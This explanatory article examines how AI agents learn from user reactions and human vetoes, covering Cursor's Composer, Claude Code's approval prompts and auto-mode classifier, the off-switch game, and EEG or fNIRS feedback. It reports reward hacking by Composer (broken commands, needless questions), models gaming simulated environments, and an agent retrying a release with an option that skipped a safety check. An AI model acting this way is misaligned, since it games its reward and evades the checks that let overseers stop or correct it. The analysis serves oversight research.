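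Cursor trains the model without giving it p. It uses a policy gradient method, which lets the model vary its choices and then makes each choice more or less likely in proportion to its reward. Suppose users accept one in five suggestions at a certain kind of place in the code. Five suggestions there earn 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25 in total, so training makes suggestions less likely and showing nothing more likely. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, instead used a separate small model to score each suggestion and hid those scoring below 15%, according to a 2022 analysis that Jain cites.

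Each update must be calculated from on-policy data, meaning users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release the updated model and collect new reactions before it can take the next step. In 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from fewer unwanted suggestions. For example, if the old acceptance rate had been 30%, 100 suggestions would have produced 30 acceptances and 70 rejections. The new model would have made 79 suggestions, with about 30 acceptances and 49 rejections.

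RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an outside attempt to reproduce the method with a modified open-source editor plugin. The plugin records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. But the team had too few users to train on, so a language model scored the completions instead. The reported gain, from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, is in that model's scores, so it doesn't settle whether the method works elsewhere.

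### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and makes changes across a project. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions. Cursor also trains it on real use because simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026). In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano adds that a model sometimes detects that its environment is simulated and tries tricks there to earn more reward.

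Each round of training on real use has four steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer, and Cursor's software converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. Training uses these rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
3. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users, whose reactions feed the next round.

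The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues say the rewards are still noisy and the model needs large batches to improve. CursorBench consists of tasks from coding sessions by the company's engineers. The median task changes 181 lines of code and is described in only 390 characters, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

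Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. The results were as follows:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three results favour the new version, but they are hard to interpret. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, confidence intervals or starting rates. They also don't say how long an edit had to survive to count as persisting, or whether the percentages are relative changes. If 10% of requests had led to a dissatisfied message, a relative change would lower the rate to 9.7%, or about three fewer such messages per thousand requests.

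With Cursor's volume of use, chance alone probably doesn't explain the differences. In an earlier Cursor experiment, a better code-search tool increased the share of code that users kept by 0.3% overall and 2.6% in large codebases, according to ZenML's *Enhancing AI coding agent performance with custom semantic search* (2025). If Cursor measured both results in the same way, a 2.28% rise is substantial by comparison.

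### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also found ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of this reward hacking.

The first involved tool calls, the formatted commands Composer uses to read files or run things in the terminal. Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid command, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. As a result, Composer began producing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

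Training discarded the examples with broken commands, so it couldn't reinforce those commands directly. They presumably spread because training made other actions less likely. Suppose Composer fails nine out of ten tasks of a certain kind. Training makes the behaviour in those nine failures less likely, so something else has to become more likely, and the broken command was the one action that training never penalised. Cursor fixed this by including broken commands as negative examples.

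In the second case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to avoid risky edits remained however rarely Composer edited. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would have fallen steeply without intervention.

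Tab's rewards show why. If Composer had the same ones, any edit with less than a 25% chance of success would score worse on average than a question worth 0. Tab is meant to hold back when a suggestion is unlikely to succeed, because a programmer who sees no suggestion carries on typing, whereas one who asks Composer to fix a bug and gets a question loses time and still has the bug. Cursor changed Composer's reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but hasn't published the new formula.

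This second hack also makes the persistence figure harder to trust on its own. Suppose Composer handles 80 easy requests, where users keep 90% of its edits, and 20 hard ones, where they keep 50%. Users keep 82 of the 100 edits. If Composer asks a question instead of editing in five of the hard cases, they keep about 79.5 of 95 edits, or 83.7%. That is a relative rise of 2% in persistence, although fewer requests ended in useful code. Nothing suggests that this produced Cursor's +2.28%, but the published results don't include the editing rate needed to rule it out.

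### Faults that users keep

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model is trained on real use, because it can exploit any part of the system that collects and scores reactions. But they argue that hacks are also harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. They say each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report", because real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving.

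This is reasonable for faults that users notice. A programmer whose agent keeps issuing broken commands or asking needless questions will complain or give up. But her annoyance didn't correct the second hack by itself, because the reward function encouraged the questions. Cursor's staff discovered the problem only because they were monitoring how often Composer made edits, a metric outside the reward, and they then rewrote the reward.

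The argument fails for faults that users don't notice in time. Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. By then a programmer may have seen that the code runs and passes her tests, but she probably won't have noticed that it gives the wrong date in a leap year or lets one customer read another's records. She keeps the code, and it counts as a success in training. Kongsilp's simulated customers made the same mistake when they thanked an agent that hadn't changed their booking.

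Training can then favour the version with more hidden faults. The figures below are invented, and assume hidden faults in 2% of the careful version's kept edits and 6% of the hasty version's.

| Per 1,000 edits | Careful version | Hasty version |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that users keep | 800 | 820 |
| Kept edits with a fault that surfaces later | 16 | 49 |
| Kept edits without such a fault | 784 | 771 |

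An A/B test would show a 2.5% rise in persistence for the hasty version, slightly more than Cursor measured. If the hasty version were also quicker, and its users didn't complain until later, all three of Cursor's measures could improve while the code got worse.

Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues think this will make feedback rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should help with features that plainly don't work, but it may not help with hidden faults, since a user who receives several hundred changed lines has more to check and probably reads each one less closely.

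A developer could wait longer before counting an edit as kept, and subtract reward if someone later has to repair the code. But at one release every five hours, a fault that surfaces after a week comes from a model more than 30 versions old, so the data is no longer on-policy. It may also be unclear by then whether the agent, the programmer or a later change caused the fault. Such late evidence is better suited to the tests that each new version must pass before release. If a customer's records leak because of an edit that everyone accepted, the developer can add a similar task to the tests and block any version that repeats the mistake.

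Simulated training can also catch some of these faults, because a developer can check the code with tests hidden from both the model and ordinary users. Composer's main training rewards correctness, concise code and good engineering practice, so Cursor doesn't depend on users' reactions alone. But someone has to think of each hidden test in advance, and an unusual fault can get past both the tests and the users.

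## When do users stop an AI agent, and does the stop work?

Learning from users' reactions comes too late for the customer whose records have already leaked. A veto could have prevented the leak, but only under four conditions:

- The user notices the action in time and understands it well enough to object.
- The system recognises her signal as a stop.
- Someone can still halt the action or undo it.
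- The system complies and doesn't find another way to do the same thing.

A veto works only if the user notices the bad action in time, the system recognises the stop and complies, and the action is still reversible, so the chances multiply. Suppose a user notices half of an agent's bad actions in time, the system recognises 95% of her stops and always complies, and 80% of the actions she objects to are still reversible. She then prevents only 38% of the bad actions (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.8). Recognising every stop would raise that to 40%, whereas noticing every bad action in time would raise it to 76%.

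### Approval and interruption

An agent can ask before each action, or it can act unless the user interrupts. If a calendar assistant asks before moving Thursday's meeting, the meeting stays where it is until the user answers, so she can't be too late to stop the move. If it doesn't ask, she has to be watching to stop it in time, and the move goes ahead if she says nothing.

Approving every action is slow when an agent takes many steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each user instruction led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes to over 100. If the agent asked before every action, the user could face ten or more questions per instruction, and the agent would sit idle whenever she left her desk. Letting the agent run until the user interrupts it avoids these questions,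 but the agent can delete a folder before anyone has read the command.

### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's models, provides the most detailed evidence on how people choose between the two. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could switch on full auto-approval.

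| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. It ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a change of strategy as users gain experience. In its view, new users have little reason to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work, actively monitor it and step in when something goes wrong.

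There are other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approval. The study also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start.

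Experienced users interrupt more often per turn, but they may not supervise each action more closely, because their turns may contain more actions. In the company's later study, users who seemed expert in their task set off about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices. Expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but if experienced users' turns are longer in the same proportion, they interrupt about 0.75 times per 100 actions, compared with about once for new users.

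Anthropic also used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. These were the most common:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step herself | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

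These reasons don't include preventing a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have prevented one. The last three reasons, which make up 19% of the total, don't necessarily reflect any fault in the agent's work. A system that treated every stop as disapproval would penalise an agent even when the user stopped it because it had already helped enough.

Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about a third of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval for an action. The agent therefore starts some of the oversight itself, though Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

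The February study also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. All these results come from one company's models and mostly rely on labels that Claude assigned, which the researchers couldn't check against the underlying conversations.

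### Approval fatigue

Auto-approval may instead have risen because of habituation, with people seeing so many harmless requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which explains why an automated check would replace most of the prompts, puts the figure at 97%.

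The approval rate alone can't show that people have stopped paying attention. Suppose that five of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, and that two users each approve 97% of all requests. A careful user might reject all five dangerous requests and 25 others that she dislikes, while an inattentive one might reject one dangerous request and 29 harmless ones.

Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they clearly don't approve everything. The difference may have more to do with how strongly users feel than with how closely they pay attention. In the company's study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, so they probably have stronger views about plans than about how to carry them out.

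An experiment provides better evidence of inattention. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, some of the decline could be due to differences between the testers who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't. Anthropic was also defending a change to its product. Even so, a rejection rate this low is strong evidence that people don't usually check a command before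 they click "approve".

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found a similar pattern. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so knowing the danger is apparently not enough to make developers review actions closely. The survey relies on developers' own accounts and can't show why knowing of incidents is associated with less careful approval.

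Interruptions are also only a small part of how users object. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. Users pushed back in writing in 45.7% of turns, about ten times as often as they interrupted the agent (4.5%). They kept more of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly all the committed code than in sessions where they shared the writing, but that code introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line. Baumann and colleagues note that users may have kept more because the code suited them better or because they checked it less.

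Users can approve prompts out of habit and still monitor the agent's work. A programmer may click through permission prompts but notice when the agent is building the wrong feature. Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that they follow the general direction of the work, but not that they would catch one dangerous command among a hundred harmless ones. The August experiment tested only people who were answering prompts. Nobody appears to have planted a dangerous action in an auto-approved session and measured how often the user stops it in time.

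Users may pay more attention if an agent asks fewer, larger questions. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two preferred check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened. The survey did not measure whether users would catch more mistakes this way.

### The off-switch game

Even an attentive user can stop an agent only if the agent complies. An agent with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that an agent can have a reason to let a human switch it off if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

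In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot's goal is to maximise her utility, but it doesn't know U. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either permit it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

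0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2

A perfect overseer permits the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring to her is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The difference of 6 is the expected harm that her veto prevents. Her decision to press the switch gives the robot new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this goal never loses by deferring to a rational human, and strictly gains if it is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad for her.

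Real overseers are less reliable. The table extends the example to some of them. The rejection rates for tired overseers come from the August experiment, and the 3% rate at which they stop good actions is an assumption.

| Overseer | Value of deferring |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 8 |
| Watches 20% of the time; the action goes ahead if she isn't watching | 3.2 |
| Available 20% of the time; the opportunity lapses if she doesn't answer | 1.6 |
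| Always answers, but stops only 13.6% of bad actions | 2.58 |
| Always answers, but stops only 5% of bad actions | 2.06 |

The second row is calculated as 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2. In the third row, the robot does better by acting without permission, because missed opportunities lose more value on average than the human's occasional vetoes save. In the last row, even a small penalty for waiting would cancel the advantage of asking. Approval fatigue therefore weakens both the user's protection and the robot's incentive to ask.

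Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify when the incentive disappears. If the robot is certain of U, deferring is best only if the human never makes a mistake. For an uncertain robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human permits an action worth U, and π′(U) measures how quickly that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is uncertain and her decisions depend closely on the action's value. The second is the value that would be lost if her overrides were random. A confident robot with an erratic overseer therefore does better by ignoring her. The paper's example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

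*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) rejects as unrealistic the assumptions that the robot's belief is normally distributed and that human error takes one particular form. It shows that, for any belief and any pattern of human irrationality, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible would leave it too unsure of what people want to be useful. The result also depends on the robot having no way to learn about U except through the switch. Otherwise, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. The human also has to know what she is permitting, unlike the user in Long and Chilton's flight example.

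Above all, the game assumes that the robot's goal is the human's utility, which training on users' reactions doesn't guarantee. Composer's broken commands, for example, protected its reward but left its users worse off. Agents can also bypass a safeguard without planning to avoid being switched off. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a safety check rejected an agent's attempt to release software, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check.

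### Training a blocker on human vetoes

If people can't watch every action, software might learn to veto on their behalf. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this in three Atari games, with these steps:

1. A person watched an untrained agent play a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours and blocked every action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*. A safe action replaced each blocked one, and the agent received a penalty.
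2. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict which actions the person would block. They set it to block even doubtful actions, since missing a catastrophe was worse than stopping a harmless move.
3. The Blocker took over, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. The *Pong* Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one that the researchers had trained to seek catastrophes.

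In a comparison, agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, an agent that had learned to avoid the forbidden zone gradually forgot the penalty for entering it and had to enter again to relearn. The veto therefore had to remain in force even after an agent had learned from it.

The Blocker was less successful in *Road Runner*, where dying on the first level counted as a catastrophe. Agents can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating that level than by going on to the next. After 16 million frames, an agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, and the Blocker apparently did not classify this position as dangerous. The death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight.

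The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and found mistakes in the labels. Twenty minutes of corrections reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20, to 0.0001 per frame. The rate without oversight was 0.005. A few careless or missed vetoes can evidently leave a gap that an agent finds through ordinary trial and error.

The method also requires a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

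C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. In *Pong*, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Training a Blocker from that agent's behaviour would have taken about 110 days. A safer agent gives its overseer fewer mistakes to veto, so the Blocker takes longer to train. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimate at least a year of watching.

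The agent could avoid every catastrophe at the last moment, so the overseer only had to recognise immediate danger. Later work in another simple environment, *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), raised a blocker's accuracy an average of 20% by training it on data from an agent that learns a model of its surroundings. But accuracy is the wrong measure if the blocker's remaining errors are catastrophes it lets through.

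### Blockers in today's coding agents

Current coding agents avoid most of this labour by starting with a general language model and written rules. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks a proposed action against the rules and the user's messages, then allows or blocks it. The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

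Human vetoes still help to test the classifier. Anthropic collected 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, which employees had either denied at the time or flagged afterwards. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

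In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Automatic blockers therefore also have to determine how far an endorsement extends.

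In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so combining the two would have raised the total from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. However, this compares auto mode with tired or careless reviewers. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

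According to Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, a similar classifier at Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and gives the agent a reason for each block, and the agent can often find a safer alternative. Cursor interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. This saves her attention for difficult cases, but it also leaves the system with fewer vetoes from which to learn her limits.

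### Actions that nobody can take back

Most agent actions are reversible, so users can still undo them after a late veto. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of nearly a million actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But the risk grows with the length of the task. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be 8% in a task with 10 actions and 55% in a task with 100. In practice, these actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work.

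Because irreversible actions are rare, a system could ask the user only about those and let them undo the rest. For 1,000 actions, that would mean about eight prompts instead of 1,000, few enough that the user might read them. Claude Code already does something similar. It allows edits inside a project without a prompt or a classifier check, since the user can review them later through version control. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, developers asked for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible in more than half of the responses.

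The system still has to recognise which actions are irreversible, and this may not be clear from the command alone. Resetting a project to its last saved version is harmless if nothing has changed since, but destroys work if the user has unsaved edits. Anthropic therefore gives its classifier the current state of the project before such a command runs.

Whether a change can be undone also depends on other people. The calendar user can move her meeting back to Thursday, but the supplier may already have read the notification and booked a train for Friday. If the assistant waited ten minutes before notifying him, she could undo the change first, but only if she checked her calendar in that time. When a later correction wouldn't help, as with a large payment, the agent should wait for her answer before acting.

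## Can faces and brain signals show that an agent has erred?

Facial expressions and brain activity could alert an agent to an error sooner than a click, without any deliberate act by the user. A user will probably frown within a second or two of noticing an unwanted change, but may need several minutes to find the undo button. Researchers have tested this mostly with people watching robots and simple games. In those settings, software can often tell good performance from bad from these signals, especially if it has already learned from recordings of the same person. There is much less evidence that the signals show what a person wants, and most of the robots that have learned from them were simulated.

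### Facial expressions

Before an agent can learn from a frown, software must estimate what the frown implies about the task. Cui and colleagues presented one method for this, EMPATHIC, in 2020. According to *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), EMPATHIC decodes facial expressions and gestures into statistics about the task, then uses those statistics to update the agent's policy in real time. DQN-TAMER, a simpler method from 2018, counts a happy face as positive reward and a sad one as negative.

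Treating pleasant emotions as approval and unpleasant ones as disapproval fails when the emotion doesn't match the quality of the agent's action. For example, a user may laugh because a calendar assistant has booked a dentist's appointment for midnight. Software trained on faces recorded during events already known to be good or bad could learn that people sometimes smile at mistakes.

Expressions also differ between people and settings. Software may misread someone who frowns when she concentrates, and the same user probably shows less in a shared office than alone at home. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, object that systems of this kind assume a new user will move and speak much like the people in the training data, which can exclude people with motor or speech impairments. They add that recordings are hard to collect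 and share because the methods rely on private training data.

### From a brain response to a reward

Brain signals don't require the user to move at all. The one that researchers have used most for detecting errors is the error-related potential (ErrP), a brief change in electrical activity after a person notices a mistake. Decoding it takes three steps:

1. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software notes the moment of each action by the agent and cuts out the stretch of recording that follows.
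2. During calibration, volunteers watch a mixture of correct and wrong actions. The researchers know which is which, so they can train a classifier to tell the two sets of recordings apart.
3. When the agent takes a new action, the classifier estimates the probability p that the recording after it contains an ErrP.

The timing has to be precise because the response is brief and comes quickly. In *Coordinating With a Robot Partner Affects Neural Processing Related to Action Monitoring*, participants and a partner tilted a tablet to keep a virtual ball on a circular track. When the researchers disturbed the ball, a response appeared about 200–300 milliseconds later. It was stronger with a robot arm as the partner than with another person, so a classifier calibrated with one partner may need recalibrating for another.

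Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, turn the classifier's estimate directly into a reward:

r = 1 − p

An action with p = 0.9 earns a reward of 0.1, and one with p = 0.2 earns 0.8. The training algorithm combines this reward with ordinary ones, such as a reward for finishing the task.

Even a poor classifier can be useful for training. Suppose it labels each action correct or wrong, which gives the agent a reward of 1 or 0, and it is right 70% of the time for correct and wrong actions alike. Correct actions receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.3. Many individual rewards are misleading, but over thousands of actions the random errors largely cancel out and the difference of 0.4 remains. If the classifier is right only half the time, both kinds average 0.5 and the agent learns nothing from the rewards.

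*Neuroadaptation in Physical Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) applied a similar idea in real time to people working physically with a robot. A neural network sorted each 1.2-second recording into one of three levels of cognitive conflict, roughly the mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. The robot's reward depended on the level.

### A robot arm trained on old recordings

Kim and colleagues tested their reward on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a red can and place it at a marked spot without hitting four other objects on the table. One version received only a reward for success and penalties for collisions. A second also received a hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path. A third received the EEG reward instead of the path reward. The table shows how often each version completed the task.

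| Stage of training | Success and collisions only | With EEG reward | With path reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle | 1% | 17% | 25% |
| Late | 0% | 39% | 54% |

The EEG reward clearly helped an arm that otherwise learned almost nothing. Kim and colleagues call the EEG reward's performance comparable to the path reward's. That is generous given the 15-point gap, though results varied a lot between runs. Giving the EEG reward more weight sped up learning and improved the final results.

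The classifiers worked reasonably well on people whose data they had not been trained on. Kim and colleagues repeatedly left one of 12 people out of the training data and tested the classifier on that person. Accuracy was typically 70–90%, although it was barely above chance for some people. The arm still improved with the weaker classifiers.

However, none of the 12 people had seen this arm. Kim and colleagues replayed EEG from an earlier study, in which the participants watched a different robot make mistakes. The recordings therefore can't show whether anyone wanted the arm to stay further from the bottle, and the researchers presumably had to decide themselves which simulated movements counted as errors. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can work with a reward as unreliable as a brain decoder's output, but not that a robot can discover an unstated preference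 this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis, describes the same experiment, so it adds no independent support.

### Signals from blood flow

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead to estimate how much oxygen the blood in the front of the brain is carrying. Active brain tissue draws more blood, but only after a lag of five to seven seconds, about 20 times the delay before the response to the disturbed ball. A robot that acts once a second will have taken at least five more actions before the response to the first one appears. EEG is therefore better suited to judging single actions, but fNIRS tolerates movement better and can track longer-lasting states, such as mental workload.

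Santaniello and colleagues recruited 25 people aged 19 to 27 and excluded two from the analysis. Participants either watched an agent or controlled it themselves in three tasks: landing a spacecraft, steering a bird between pipes, and moving a block with a robot arm. In the watching conditions, the agent started well, then at some point began to choose worse actions and kept failing until the attempt ended. Classifiers used the fNIRS recordings to predict whether the agent was performing well or badly or, in a harder version, well, poorly or as badly as possible.

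The table gives the range across six combinations of task and role. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases a classifier finds with the share of the cases it flags that are real.

| Who the classifier was tested on | F1, two classes | F1, three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| People it had trained on, new data | 0.61–0.72 | 0.35–0.51 |
| New people | 0.44–0.54 | 0.26–0.33 |
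| New people, after calibration | 0.52–0.57 | 0.35–0.51 |

The classifiers averaged 0.67 and 0.46 for people already in the training data. For new people, they were mostly at or below chance. Calibrating them with about a fifth of a new person's data helped, but the two-class classifiers were still only slightly better than guessing. Models trained and tested on a single person did best, at 0.79 and 0.75.

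The scores for familiar people may be too high. Each classifier used stretches of recording lasting five to seven seconds, with a new stretch starting every second or two, so neighbouring stretches shared most of their data. If neighbouring stretches were split between the training and test sets, much of the test data would also have been in the training set.

The method also depends on mistakes lasting. Each stretch's label reflected the agent's performance at the end of that stretch, when the blood-flow response to that performance had barely begun. The method could still work here because an agent that began failing kept failing. It would work less well for an assistant that makes one bad calendar change among 20 good ones.

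Boredom may also have weakened the signal. Participants said that watching the spacecraft and the bird was boring. With three classes, the score was 0.35, close to chance, for people watching the bird and 0.51 for people steering it. The higher score may partly reflect the effort of playing badly, which is different from judging someone else's play.

### Training a robot on fNIRS recordings

The 2026 follow-up by Santaniello and colleagues used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot that picks up and places a cube. It worked offline: the robot learned from old recordings and the robot movements that went with them, and nobody reacted to what it was learning. The researchers tried using the decoded signal to change three quantities in the robot's training:

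- the reward for each action;
- the Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward from taking an action in a given state;
- the priority of each recorded experience, which determines how often the robot learns from it.

In each case, they multiplied a typical value for the class of action the decoder had detected by the decoder's confidence, then added the result to the robot's Q-value for the action. For example, suppose the robot's Q-value for an action is 2, good actions have an average Q-value of 3, and the decoder is 70% confident that the action was good. The adjusted Q-value is 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.1, before a final scaling.

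Changing the Q-values improved learning most, whether alone or combined with the other changes. Changing the priorities helped modestly, and changing the reward made little or no difference. The signal was most useful at the start of training. It did not help if the researchers introduced it after the robot's success rate had passed 20%.

The failure of the reward method may not contradict Kim and colleagues' result, because the two comparisons had different baselines. Kim and colleagues' arm hardly ever succeeded without the EEG reward, so almost any guidance was likely to help. The fNIRS robot used an algorithm already known to learn this task well, which left less room for improvement.

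To check that the brain signal was responsible for the gains, Santaniello and colleagues randomly reversed some of the decoder's answers. The gains shrank as they reversed more answers. This shows that the robot benefited from accurate answers, but not necessarily that the accuracy came from brain activity. If the decoder had trained on some of the recordings used in the test, it could have memorised their labels, and reversing its answers would have reduced the gains in the same way.

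The labels are also a problem, because researchers calculated them by comparing the agent's actions with those of near-optimal policies instead of asking participants what they thought. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not reflect participants' real judgements. If a participant liked a slow, cautious route, the decoder would have learned to treat her approval as the response to a bad action.

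### Wrong goal or wrong method?

Even with a perfect error detector, an agent must still work out what it did wrong. In September 2026, KAIST, a South Korean science and technology institute, announced a partial solution called Neural Value Alignment. The method, developed with Microsoft Research Asia, uses EEG to distinguish two kinds of mistake. The study, with Xin Xu as first author, had appeared online in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August.

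The method addresses what the researchers call goal–action ambiguity. A person who picks up a cup may want to drink from it or hand it to someone, and a thirsty person could reach for the cup or for a bottle. An agent that sees only behaviour can therefore misunderstand either the goal or the preferred way of reaching it. Neural Value Alignment looks for a different brain response to each misunderstanding:

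| Brain response | Meaning in this system | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction error | The agent has pursued the wrong goal | Searches again for what the person wants |
| State prediction error | The goal is right, but the method is unexpected | Keeps the goal and changes its method |

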